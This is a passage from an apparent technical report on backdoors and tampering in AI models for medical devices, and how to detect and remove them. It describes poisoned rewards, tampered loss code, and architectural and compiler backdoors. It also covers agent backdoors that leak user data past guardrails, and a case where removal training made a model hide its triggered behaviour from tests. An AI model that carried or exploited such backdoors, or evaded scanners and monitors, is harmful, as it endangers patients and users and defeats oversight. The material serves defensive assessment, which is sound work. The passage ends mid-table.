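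When a model is trained from stored logs, as in Gao and colleagues' work, an attacker can also target the recorded rewards. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites these rewards so that good strategies look poor and poor ones look good. Gao and colleagues' design calculates each reward from the logged beta activity and amplitude. This gives a reviewer a strong check, because a short script can recompute every stored reward and list the ones that don't match. The script would miss an attacker who had also altered the logged beta activity.

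Language models often learn from a reward based on human preferences rather than a written formula. People compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then trains to score well with the reward model. According to *GREAT* (2025), earlier experiments steered models by poisoning as little as 1% to 5% of these comparisons. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes one such experiment by Rando and Tramèr, in which specific words such as "SUDO" triggered malicious behaviour. It also reports that a small amount of poisoned data planted a backdoor in training with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a person checks the answers.

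These are laboratory results on general language models. A reviewer of a clinical product should ask for the reward model and the raw comparisons used to train it. Hospitals never receive the reward model, so a bill of materials that lists only the delivered parts would omit it.

### The training code

The objective in the specification can differ from the one in the code. For example, the invented stimulator's settings file could set λ = 1 while a line elsewhere in the program multiplies the penalty on current by six. A reviewer who read only the settings file would miss this and approve the objective.

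In 2021 researchers described a less obvious version, in which tampered code for computing the loss plants a backdoor. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, explain that such a "blind" attacker submits training code, waits for the project to accept it and cannot react to what happens during training. In outline, the code adds a second goal:

loss used in training = ordinary loss + w × loss on inputs that carry the trigger

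where w sets how much the hidden goal counts. The dataset on disk stays clean and its labels stay correct, so none of the checks on training data would find anything. More recently, Rahaman and colleagues showed in experiments that a malicious add-on to widely used training software can make a backdoor attack succeed even if the maker's own code is clean.

The maker's engineers and contractors can change the training code it writes, and the maintainers of every package it downloads can change the rest. Changes to the maker's code show up in its version history, but a change to a package may show up only as a new version number. Hidden computation may also slow training, though few teams would investigate a run that took slightly longer than the last one.

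Reviewers can usefully read the short part of the code that computes the loss, but nobody can read all the packages. A more practical check is to repeat single training steps. The maker saves the weights before and after some randomly chosen steps, along with the data used in each. The reviewer runs the same steps in a separately written program and compares the resulting weights. Comparing the logged loss is weaker, because tampered code could log the ordinary loss and train on a different one. The works cited here do not test the weight comparison against real tampered software, and code that only rarely interfered with training could escape it.

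If the model is small, the maker can test it more fully by repeating the whole training run on a separate computer. Repeating a run as small as Steffen and Cannon's takes little computing, but a device maker could hardly repeat the training of a foundation model. The second computer needs software packages from an independently built source, or both runs may contain the same tampering. Different chips also add numbers in slightly different orders, which makes the weights drift apart during training, so the maker should use the same type of chip and the same random starting values. If it instead accepts large differences between the two sets of weights, it could miss a backdoor.

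### The delivered weights

An attacker who cannot influence training can still alter the trained model. The possible attacks differ in who could carry them out and where a reviewer has to look.

| What changes | Who could change it | Trace | What a reviewer can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole weights file | Holder of a repository account; staff with access to the maker's storage | The file differs from the publisher's | The file's hash, against a trusted record |
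| An adapter | Its publisher; a contractor | A small extra file beside an unchanged model | Both files, and tests of the two together |
| The file format | Anyone who uploads a model | Commands inside the file | The contents, before any program loads them |
| The model's structure | Author of the model's code; supplier of an automated design tool | Extra operations | The list of operations, against the published design |
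| The converted version | Author of the conversion software; chip supplier | The compiled file does more than the original | The operations in the compiled file; outputs of both versions |
| Numbers in memory | Someone close to the device; other software on the same computer | Possibly none after a restart | Memory protection and fault tests |

A substituted model file or adapter can have different weights but the same size and layout as the original, so it looks the same to a person. A hash, a short fingerprint of a file, shows whether it matches a trusted copy. Studying the weights is less dependable. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites theoretical work by Goldwasser and colleagues on altered weights that no practical computation can distinguish from clean ones.

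An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a large model's behaviour without changing the large model's file. In a common design, the developer leaves a table of weights W alone and adds the product of two thin tables, A and B:

W + A × B

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter for it made from thin tables 8 numbers wide contains 65,536, about 0.4% as many. A maker could download a sound foundation model, confirm its hash and then load a tampered adapter from a stranger. Testing the foundation model alone would not detect the tampering, so the maker has to test the combination it will ship.

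A file in Python's pickle format, long a common way to store models, can run commands when a program opens it. Even if the weights in the file are sound, the commands might alter another model on the maker's computer or copy the key that signs updates. Formats that store only numbers avoid this problem, and a maker can convert a doubtful file to one of them on an isolated computer. Childress and colleagues list two documented incidents of tampered AI software: malware in models on Hugging Face in February 2024, and a hijacked package in test versions of PyTorch, a popular training program, in December 2022.

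**Altered structure.** A model's file may also specify which operations the device performs and in what order. An architecture-level backdoor adds operations, such as a side branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears and then overrides the normal result. Retraining does not remove the branch because it does not depend on learned weights.

A branch like this can affect more than one patient's result. Cloud software often processes inputs from several users together, and Childress and colleagues report that a structural backdoor can leak or change the results of other users in the same group. If a hospital sends scans to a shared service, another customer's input could therefore expose or alter the hospital's results.

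People often miss these branches. Childress and colleagues cite a user study by Langford and colleagues in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed one. If three reviewers worked independently, each with that chance, all three would miss it about a quarter of the time. Using a program to compare the model's operations with the published design avoids reviewer fatigue, but a maker may not have the design for a downloaded model.

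The security company Protect AI scans public models on Hugging Face. In six months it examined 4.47 million model versions and reported about 352,000 findings across 51,700 models. The findings cover many kinds of unsafe or suspicious features, so their total is not a count of backdoors. Some models contained suspicious branches. Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can activate these branches, and they call them suspicious rather than confirmed attacks.

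**Conversion.** Software that converts a model to run on a chip can add a branch that the original model lacks. Childress and colleagues describe ImpNet, a laboratory demonstration in which a tampered compiler added a hidden trigger detector. The original model had no backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. The maker of the invented stimulator could therefore inspect its decoder thoroughly before conversion and still put a backdoored version in the implant.

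Running the same recordings through the original and converted models is a good test for ordinary conversion errors, but it will not reveal a dormant branch unless one of the recordings contains the trigger. If the chip supplier offers a second, unrelated conversion tool, converting the model with both tools and comparing the resulting operations is more likely to expose such a branch.

Engineers can compress a model by rounding its weights or by training a smaller network to imitate it. Either step produces a new model that needs its own tests. Gao and colleagues replaced a network that had layers of 400 and 300 units with one that had layers of 20 and 10, which cut the multiplications per decision from about 124,000 to about 400. They tested both versions in patients.

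Nguyen and colleagues trained 80 small networks to imitate one good controller. In simulation, 18 came within three percentage points of that controller's effect on beta activity, and 21 did worse than no stimulation. Strong compression caused these failures, with no attacker involved. Someone able to choose which small network to release, or how strongly to compress it, could therefore weaken treatment without writing malicious code.

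Rounding can also change behaviour. Suppose ten parts of a decoder each contribute 0.4 mA, for a total of 4 mA. If the conversion rounds each contribution to the nearest whole number, the total becomes zero. Real conversion rounds far more finely, but an attacker might choose weights whose small rounding errors add up instead of cancelling out. The model would then pass every test before rounding and misbehave only afterwards. The sources for this section contain no measurements of such an attack on a medical or neural device, so the practical advice is to run the acceptance tests on the file that goes into the implant.

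**Memory faults.** A single flipped bit can change a weight enormously. In a common 32-bit format, flipping one bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In an 8-bit whole number, the worst flip turns 3 into −125, a change of only 128. An experiment by Breier and colleagues also found that single faults affected 8-bit whole numbers less than the longer formats.

*Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar et al., 2026) reviews that experiment and many others. Attackers have caused faults with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and brief power-supply disturbances, all of which require physical access or proximity. Rowhammer requires neither, because software on the same computer causes the fault by accessing memory in a particular pattern. One Rowhammer study found that most models had at least one parameter whose corruption cut accuracy by more than 90%,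 and another attacked medical-imaging models running on graphics processors. A hospital server that runs other people's software is more exposed to Rowhammer than an implant is.

Hommes and colleagues tested a supply-chain attack that plants a backdoor in a model and activates it with a fault during a calculation. They caused the fault with an electromagnetic pulse or a disturbance of the power supply. They ran the experiments on a Cortex-M4, a common small processor, with models that classify handwritten digits and everyday pictures. The input carries no trigger, so checking it does not reveal the backdoor. The stored weights do not change after delivery, so their hash still matches.

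This attack requires both the tampered model and someone close to the device at the right moment, so it is a poor way to harm many patients. It is less clear whether a pulse could reach a processor inside the body. Hommes and colleagues list an earlier experiment, from 2026, with a microcontroller in ballistic gel, which imitates body tissue, so researchers have begun to look at the question.

### Whether backdoors survive fine-tuning

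If the public model behind the invented stimulator contained a backdoor, the maker would like to know whether fine-tuning on clean recordings removed it.

The simplified formula for the white square in the chest X-rays suggests that fine-tuning on clean images might not remove the backdoor, because those images don't directly cause training to change the weight that responds to the square. In a real network, though, fine-tuning may disturb the backdoor by accident.

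In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested this on language-model agents that use software tools or browse websites. The backdoor made an agent send a user's information to the attacker. After fine-tuning on clean examples, attack success stayed above 90% on the tool tasks and at 100% on the web tasks. For the web tasks, they fine-tuned on a clean version of the same dataset they had originally poisoned.

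The starting models were extreme cases, with 50% of the training data poisoned for the tool tasks and 25% for the web tasks. A real attacker would probably plant a weaker backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues also tested a model with a more realistic 5% of its training data poisoned. They trained it further with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks, rewarding only task completion. After three passes, its success at ordinary tasks had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success had barely changed.

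The table lists these results alongside the EEG calibration tests by Jiang and colleagues and a comparison by Langford and colleagues that Childress and colleagues report.

| Starting model | Later training on clean data | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using agent, 50% poisoned | Up to 5,000 examples, mostly of other tasks | Not given here | Above 90% |
| Web agent, 25% poisoned | Clean version of the original data | Not given here | 100% |
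| Tool-using agent, 5% poisoned | Reinforcement learning on 200 tasks | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| EEG decoder, imagined movement | About 29 trials from a new user | 96.6% | 72.7% |
| EEG decoder, P300 | About 660 trials from a new user | 83.2% | 11.0% |
| Image model, backdoor in the weights | All weights reset, then full retraining | Not given here | Under 2% |
| Image model, backdoor in the structure | All weights reset, then full retraining | Not given here | 96.2% |

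The image results are the easiest to explain, because resetting every weight erases what the weights had learned but leaves an added branch in place. The agents and the EEG decoders differ in model size, backdoor strength, trigger type and amount of clean data, so it is unclear which difference matters. Souly and colleagues also saw a backdoor weaken slowly during further training on clean text, so persistence is common but not universal.

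The EEG results are the closest evidence for the stimulator, although they come from scalp recordings and small networks. The maker should assume that a backdoor in the public model would survive fine-tuning, unless it deliberately removes the backdoor and can show that the removal worked. It can test part of this assumption by planting a known backdoor in a copy of the public model, applying its own fine-tuning, compression and conversion to the copy, and measuring attack success after each step. The results will apply only to that kind of backdoor, since one with a different trigger could behave quite differently.

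## Inspecting a model before accepting it

A maker that cannot repeat the training of a model it receives can still run the model on test data, examine the weights for signs of tampering, and search for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. The maker of the hypothetical stimulator needs to know how much each check can establish before it accepts the public model or releases its own decoder.

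### What ordinary validation can establish

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the inputs it meets in use. If the maker tests n of those inputs, chosen at random, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model passes all n tests on randomly chosen inputs, its maker can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 3/n of inputs. For 3,000 tests, that limit is about 0.1%, so a stimulator that makes one decision a second could still fail up to about 86 times a day.

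The rule needs a definition of failure that a good model can avoid, such as a current that differs by more than 1 mA from the one a clinician would choose. It also needs independent tests. Three thousand consecutive seconds of data from one resting patient are very alike, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

The bound covers only inputs like the ones tested. The threat model included a trigger that occurs naturally in one second out of a million. A random sample of 3,000 seconds has a 0.3% chance of containing it, and the maker would need about 3 million seconds, or 35 days of recording, for a 95% chance. An artificial trigger, like the white square on the X-rays, never appears in ordinary data, so no amount of ordinary testing will reveal it.

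Validation is much better at finding tampering that has no trigger, such as an altered objective that makes the decoder undertreat patients, as long as the test measures symptoms.

### Analysing the weights

A large part of the evidence on inspecting models comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, describe two main ways to find a backdoor after training. One is weight analysis, which doesn't require running the model on any input. A typical version has four steps:

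1. Collect reference models of the same design, some clean and some with backdoors planted on purpose.
2. Summarise each layer of each model in a few figures, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns.
3. Train a simple classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones using these figures.
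4. Compute the same figures for the delivered model and let the classifier score it.

A backdoor leaves traces because the model has to give the attacker's chosen answer for almost any input that carries the trigger. In many common networks, the final layer therefore builds up unusually large positive weights for that answer. Suppose a decoder chooses between five hand movements, and the final-layer weights for the five add up to 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 3.8. Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier, divides the gap next to the suspicious value by the whole range:

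Q = (3.8 − 2.3) / (3.8 − 2.0) = 0.83

The usual cut-off for five values is about 0.71, so the fifth movement is worth examining further. The invented stimulator's only output is a current, so there is nothing to compare it with. The comparison also fails for a pneumonia detector with two classes, because neither of two values can be an outlier.

If the stimulator's maker has a trusted earlier version of a model, it can subtract the old weights from the new ones and analyse the difference. Reese and colleagues found that detection was much easier when every model came from a single known source. The comparison would help the maker check whether a contractor planted a backdoor during fine-tuning. But if the public model already contained the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove most of the evidence.

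Another difficulty is that someone can rearrange the units inside a layer without changing what the network computes, so a classifier that compares weights position by position may pick up only noise. One TrojAI team therefore sorted the weights by size before classifying the models. The team measured how well the classifier ranked backdoored models above clean ones, using AUROC. Sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54, little better than guessing, to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits. It lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80 for a set of fine-tuned image models, where the positions carried useful information.

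Weight analysis works best on small networks that need most of their capacity for the task, because a backdoor in a large network with spare capacity can consist of many tiny weight changes. A decoder small enough for an implant is therefore a fairly good candidate, although compression can create or hide suspicious patterns in the weights. The maker should analyse the decoder before and after compression, and compare the compressed version with reference models compressed in the same way.

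### Reconstructing a trigger

The other method, which Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that would make the model misbehave. For an image model, the inspector starts with some clean images and picks an answer that an attacker might want, such as "clear". A program then places a trial pattern on every image x:

altered image = (1 − m) × x + m × pattern

where m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, 0 leaving the pixel alone and 1 replacing it. The program adjusts the mask and the pattern little by little to reduce

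error in reaching the chosen answer + c × size of the mask

where c sets how strongly it prefers small masks. It repeats the search for every possible answer. If a patch covering 1% of the image turns every scan "clear", while turning them all to "pneumonia" takes changes to a third of the image, the inspector has a suspect. The last step is to put the reconstructed patch on new images and measure its attack success rate.

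The resulting patch is more useful than a score from weight analysis, because the inspector can show it to the supplier and demonstrate what it does. It also takes much longer to obtain. According to two 2026 papers on faster detectors, an early method called Neural Cleanse needed over eight days for a model with 250 classes. A TrojAI team cut the scanning time by 62% to 99% by spending most of the effort on the answers whose patterns were shrinking fastest.

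Words can't be changed gradually as pixels can, so another TrojAI method for text models replaces the unknown trigger word with a mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusts the proportions and then examines the words that dominate. For large language models, BAIT reconstructs the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence tends to complete it once given the first word, so BAIT tries each possible first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns abnormally high probability. In a test on 125 language models, BAIT reached an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted for the test. Because BAIT depends on a fixed response, it would have much less to detect in a clinical model that recommends a dangerous drug combination in different words for each patient.

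Attackers can also adapt to trigger reconstruction, which searches for a backdoor's trigger by gradual adjustment. TrojAI researchers designed GRASP, a method of training a backdoor that makes its trigger harder to find this way. Backdoors trained with GRASP evaded reconstruction and were no less effective.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

Research teams received some labelled models for practice and sent their detectors as packaged software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST used computers without internet access to run each detector on models the team had never seen. The programme built 19,264 models for this purpose, about half of them with backdoors.

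The table gives the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in seven rounds. The figures for weight analysis may not all come from the secret test models. The last column includes a few related methods that examine a model's behaviour without reconstructing a complete trigger.

| Models inspected | Secret test models | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction and related methods |
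|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Game-playing agents, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic classifiers, February 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | None listed | 1.00 |

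The perfect score for language models comes from testing only 12 models. If six were clean and the detector raised no false alarms on them, its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 40% (calculated exactly, because the 3/n approximation is too rough for so few models). Reese and colleagues themselves call large language models an unsolved security challenge, because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and the trigger may be an abstract topic or the course of a conversation.

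A detector can overfit to the backdoors it has seen. The teams could submit a new version about twice a day and keep whichever scored better, which gradually fits a detector even to secret models. NIST therefore held back a third set of models to measure the effect. The two object-detection rounds show how much a narrow collection of models can inflate a detector's score. A simple classifier of the weights scored 0.96 in August 2022, when all the models came from two designs and one dataset, but the same method scored 0.52 in February 2023, when the designs and datasets varied more.

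A classifier trained to detect one trigger sometimes also works on models with a different one. On small networks trained to recognise clothing, such a classifier scored up to 0.99.

Reese and colleagues report that a detection technique that works on images often fails on text, and that the teams had to do significant work for each new domain. Techniques transferred better within a domain. A detector for game-playing agents scored 0.99 in one environment and 0.98 in another without any adjustment. None of the programme's categories covers medical images or brain signals, so a supplier that offers a scanner "validated in TrojAI" for an EEG decoder should have to show new results on EEG decoders.

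Models can also learn shortcuts, called natural backdoors, without being attacked. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. A medical model might similarly associate severe disease with a marker that one hospital prints on its scans, if that hospital sends mostly severe cases. Trigger reconstruction may find the marker and raise an alarm although nobody attacked the model. One TrojAI team reduced such alarms by checking whether a reconstructed trigger used only the features that ordinarily distinguish the two classes, which improved an existing scanner's accuracy by between 17% and 41%. The maker should still treat a natural backdoor as a defect, since it could harm patients and an attacker could exploit it.

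Reese and colleagues found it difficult to tell a backdoored model from a badly trained one, so NIST built the TrojAI models to have high accuracy. Most of the EEG decoders in the poisoning experiments had modest accuracy on clean data, so a scanner would probably raise more false alarms on them than on the TrojAI models.

Weak backdoors are hard to distinguish from natural ones, which are patches that exploit a clean model. In object detectors, the triggers that one team reconstructed from backdoored models often worked only 50% to 70% of the time, and natural ones can also succeed more than half the time, so the team had to look at the model's confidence as well. This matters for the stimulator because calibration weakened the EEG backdoors without removing them. A scanner set to report only triggers that nearly always work would miss many of these weakened backdoors.

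### Detectors published in 2026

Two detectors from May 2026 are fast enough to check every model in a repository. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, which feeds random numbers directly into the last part of an image classifier, which turns internal features into a class. If the model is backdoored, its answers tend to concentrate on the attacker's class instead of spreading across the classes as a clean model's do. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which computes several statistics of the final layer's weights and compares them with those expected of clean models.

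| Detector | Tested on | Backdoored models caught | False alarms | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | Over 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, 21 types of attack | 99.03% | 2.11% | About 13 milliseconds |
| DFBScanner | Over 5,000 backdoored models, 20 types of trigger | 97.17% | 0.95% | About 1 millisecond |

These are strong laboratory results on large collections of models, including some whose backdoors came from edited weights instead of poisoned data. But the two papers share six of their seven authors, so neither is an independent check on the other. Both test only image classifiers, and both detectors look for a class that stands out, while a decoder with a single continuous output has no classes. A hospital buying an X-ray classifier could reasonably run either detector as a first check, but both would need redesigning and retesting for the stimulator.

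Detecting a backdoor built into a model's structure requires inspecting the model's operations separately. Childress and colleagues write that weight pruning and trigger reconstruction rarely address such backdoors. They also write that TrojAI's fifteenth round tested structural backdoors, but the programme's report lists that round as question answering and states that TrojAI concentrated on backdoors in the weights. The scores in the TrojAI table therefore don't provide evidence about structural backdoors.

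### The undetectability theorem

Better scanners would not be enough against every attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for an attacker who trains the model and then hands it over. Both of their results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved.

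The first result concerns an inspector who can only submit inputs and look at outputs. An attacker can add a backdoor to any model such that this inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. An inspector who can also read the model's code and weights might still notice the backdoor.

In the second result, an inspector who has the complete model and its training data still cannot tell in any practical amount of time whether the model has been compromised. This result is more troubling than the first, but the proof covers only particular simple networks whose hidden layer consists of random values. It does not establish whether a compromise could be hidden this way in the deeper networks that read scans or brain signals.

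The theorem does not imply that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, since detectors found many of them in TrojAI. It assumes an attacker with more access than a research coordinator who can only add recordings to an archive. It also concerns an inspector who receives a finished model, not a maker that can repeat the training and compare the weights.

If the maker does not trust the supplier, though, the theorem is a good reason not to base acceptance of the model on a scan.

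### Removing a backdoor

A maker that gets an alarm may want to clean an expensive model rather than discard it. It could also try to clean every model it receives, without knowing whether any has a backdoor. Ordinary fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors, as the EEG and language-model experiments showed, so researchers have developed stronger treatments. One of them, selective amnesia, first trains the model on clean examples with random labels until it can no longer perform its proper task and the backdoor no longer works. It then retrains the model on the proper task with a small set of correctly labelled examples.

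TrojAI scored removal by a measure called fidelity:

(attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Suppose a treatment reduces attack success from 90% to 9% and clean accuracy from 95% to 90%. Its fidelity is high, at 0.9 × 0.947, or about 0.85, but the trigger still works on about one image in eleven.

On street-sign classifiers, the best method reported by Reese and colleagues reached a fidelity of 0.97 in one of their tables and 0.94 in their text. Simply pruning weights reached 0.52. The best method uses an extra network to correct the model's internal activity while it runs, so a device would have to carry that network permanently.

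Language models were harder to clean. In a late 2024 snapshot of the results, the entry with the highest fidelity, 0.52, left the average attack success rate at 66%. Another entry reduced attack success to about 41%, but the models' score on a general knowledge test fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean. They also describe an experiment by other researchers in which training meant to remove a backdoor sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The unwanted behaviour remained but became harder to find in tests. A maker that treats a model should therefore not take a better test result as proof of removal. It also has to repeat the clinical validation, because treatment changes the model.

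Even if a backdoor is undetectable, a user can in theory sometimes remove its effect, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). The method relies on a known mathematical pattern in the correct answers. Suppose the correct answer is always twice the input, and the model answers correctly except at 3, the trigger, where it gives 0 instead of 6. To find the answer for 3 without entering 3, the user picks a random number, say 5, asks the model about 3 + 5 = 8 and about 5, and subtracts the second answer from the first to get 16 − 10 = 6. The attacker cannot predict which inputs the user will choose, so a backdoor that affects only a few inputs seldom changes the result.

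The proofs apply when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to another class of functions with a suitably simple structure. An attacker cannot break this condition by training the model differently, because it depends on the medical problem. But the relation between a chest X-ray and pneumonia is not known to have such a structure, nor is the relation between a second of brain activity and the right current. A maker could look for a smaller part of its device where the condition holds, such as a calibration formula. For the decoder as a whole, the result justifies more research but cannot yet serve as a security control.

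### From a scan to a risk

A device maker can't decide how to act on a scanner's alarm from an AUROC alone. The maker needs to know the share of compromised models the scanner catches and the share of clean models it flags, both at the threshold the maker will use, and needs an estimate of how common compromised models are.

Suppose that 1 delivered model in 1,000 is compromised, and that a scanner catches 90% of those and flags 5% of clean models. Out of 100,000 models, the results would be:

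| | Alarm | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, about 1.8%, are real, so a maker that accused its supplier after every alarm would almost always be wrong. The sensible response is to hold the model back and investigate by reconstructing a trigger, testing it on new inputs and comparing the model file with a trusted copy.

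Passing inspection lowers the risk that a model is compromised from 0.1% to about 0.01%. With the rates Yu and colleagues report for HTell, about 4.5% of alarms would be real, and passing would lower the risk to about 0.001%.

The starting figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has measured the real one for medical devices. The catch rate is just as uncertain because it comes from tests on backdoors that researchers chose to plant. If half of the real attackers know the scanner and build backdoors that it flags no more often than clean models, 5% of the time, it catches only 47.5% of compromised models overall. A pass then lowers the risk from 0.1% to about 0.055%, which is a cut of less than half instead of the apparent tenfold cut.

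A second scanner helps if it looks for something different from the first. Suppose both have the same error rates, their mistakes are independent, and the maker investigates only when both flag a model. About 24% of the joint alarms are then real, but the number of compromised models missed rises from 10 to 19. The mistakes of HTell and DFBScanner would probably not be independent, since both examine the end of the network.

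A pass means only that the scanner, at the threshold used, found no sign of the kinds of backdoor for which its detection rate has been measured. The result applies to the exact file scanned, so if the model is converted after the scan, the result doesn't cover the version in the implant. A pass also doesn't rule out a tampered objective that weakens treatment without a trigger, because the scanner looks for triggers.

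The maker can measure the scanner's catch rate for its own device by running it on a mix of clean copies of the model and copies with planted backdoors, of the same kind it uses to test its fine-tuning. If the scanner catches all of 30 independently made backdoored copies, the 3/n rule bounds its miss rate at about 10% for backdoors of that kind. The assessor can record this bound in the assurance case, along with the false-alarm rate on the clean copies and the triggers and attack methods the maker tried.

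## Checking a model while the device is running

A model can pass every inspection before release and still contain a backdoor, so the maker of the hypothetical stimulator may add a runtime monitor. An inspector scanning the model has to guess what the trigger looks like, while a monitor checks the real input, including any trigger. But the monitor has to check every input the device receives, within the time the device allows.

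The evidence on backdoor defences in general is weaker than the number of papers suggests. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers and found that researchers had tested over 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small pictures. The papers almost never reported how much computation the defences needed, and they rarely tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it. When Abad and colleagues retested some defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, the defences did substantially worse than published.

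### Why tampering is hard to see during use

A monitor needs a standard of normal behaviour, and often the only one available is the model's own past behaviour. Suppose the maker records the decoder's behaviour for a month and sets the monitor to flag anything that differs from it. If a tampered objective made the decoder undertreat patients from the first day, the monitor will not flag the undertreatment.

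A trigger can also look like ordinary variation. The pulse that Meng and colleagues planted in EEG recordings resembled common electrical interference. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *DetectViT* that their detector, like existing runtime detectors, cannot catch a trigger that is a natural feature of the input.

The output may not reveal tampering either. In the toy objective calculation, tampering halved the current from 4 mA to 2 mA, and the device permits both. Comparing the output with the correct answer may not help, because that answer can come too late or not at all. A patient whose pneumonia the software missed might return a week later, perhaps to another hospital. For the stimulator, nobody records what the right current was at a given second.

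An implant also has little power and, in this example, one second to make each decision. Gao and colleagues' compressed controller does so little arithmetic that running it six times per decision would add little work. Running their original network alongside it for comparison would take roughly 300 times as much work as the controller itself.

### Filtering and disturbing the input

The simplest monitor compares each input with a normal range. For the stimulator, it could check the size of the signal, its frequencies and whether the electrode still has good contact. This would catch a failing electrode or a crude trigger, but not a trigger that stays within the ranges.

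Language models need a different filter because no simple range separates harmful text from safe text. Boisvert and colleagues tested two guardrail models, which are language models that inspect what an AI agent reads and does. On tool-using tasks, attack success stayed at 100% with either guardrail. On web tasks, it was 92% without a guardrail and 85% and 93% with the two guardrails. These were software agents, but a clinical model poses a similar problem because it normally recommends drugs, and whether a recommendation is harmful depends on the patient.

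A monitor can alter an input and check whether the model's answer changes, as an early method called STRIP does. Suppose a pneumonia detector calls a scan "clear". The monitor blends the scan with ten other scans and runs the detector on each blend. The answers for an ordinary scan will vary, because the blends contain different lungs. If the scan carries a strong trigger, all ten answers may still be "clear", and the monitor flags the scan because this consistency is unusual. Blending might obscure a weak trigger, and the ten extra runs take time.

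A related test used in the TrojAI programme disturbs the model rather than the input. It switches off random units in the network five times and compares the average confidence across those runs with that of the intact network. The test assumes that confidence changes less when a trigger is present.

Reese and colleagues also describe detectors that apply many kinds of disturbance and compare the model's responses with its responses to clean data. These detectors became more accurate when their designers assumed a particular type of trigger, such as a colour filter over the whole picture. A device maker does not know which type an attacker chose, so it should ask for test results on trigger types the designers did not assume.

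Rejecting suspicious inputs can lower a model's accuracy on clean ones, even when it stops most attacks. One TrojAI team trained a rejection network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, and gave it 300 clean reference images. About 20% of attacks still succeeded, and accuracy on clean images was 84% in the backdoored classifiers and 91% in the clean ones. When a version of the network corrected the classifier's internal activity instead of rejecting the input, 7% of attacks succeeded, and accuracy was 96% in the backdoored classifiers and 98% in the clean ones. The first version's lower accuracy presumably comes mostly from clean images it rejected.

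To train the rejection network, a device maker would also have to create backdoored models and triggered images. The network can work with few reference images, making the right decision 81% of the time with one and 90% with 300. That matters in medicine, where clean data can be expensive, as Reese and colleagues point out.

A device can also clean every input without first checking whether it is suspicious. Triggers in pictures often consist of fine detail, so TrojAI researchers tried blurring the image or removing its high frequencies. Blurring an X-ray, however, could hide a hairline fracture. Filtering is less likely to remove information the stimulator needs, because its decoder could discard everything outside the beta band if it uses only that band. A trigger inside the band would still get through, and in Meng and colleagues' experiments the usual EEG filtering did not remove the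 pulse.

### Watching the model's internal activity

*DetectViT* describes a monitor for vision transformers, a type of image model that divides a picture into patches. Several parallel units in the model, called attention heads, each assign a weight to every patch. The heads concentrate on different places in an ordinary picture, but a conspicuous trigger draws nearly all of them to the same patch.

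The monitor measures this by calculating the cosine similarity between the lists of weights for each pair of heads in a layer. With four patches, a head with weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and another with (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) have a similarity of about 0.31. If both heads had the first set of weights, their similarity would be 1. The monitor averages the similarities within each layer and uses the highest average as its score.

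A faint trigger spread over the whole picture has another effect. Some heads spread their attention widely while others narrow it, so the monitor also measures how much the heads differ in concentration. It raises an alarm if either score exceeds

average score on clean pictures + 3 × standard deviation

Huang and colleagues compared their monitor with five others. The table shows the results for two attacks on image models, one that hides the backdoor in the model's final classifying part and one on a model that links pictures to text.

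| Monitor | What it examines | Backdoor in the final part: caught, false alarms | Picture-and-text model: caught, false alarms | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
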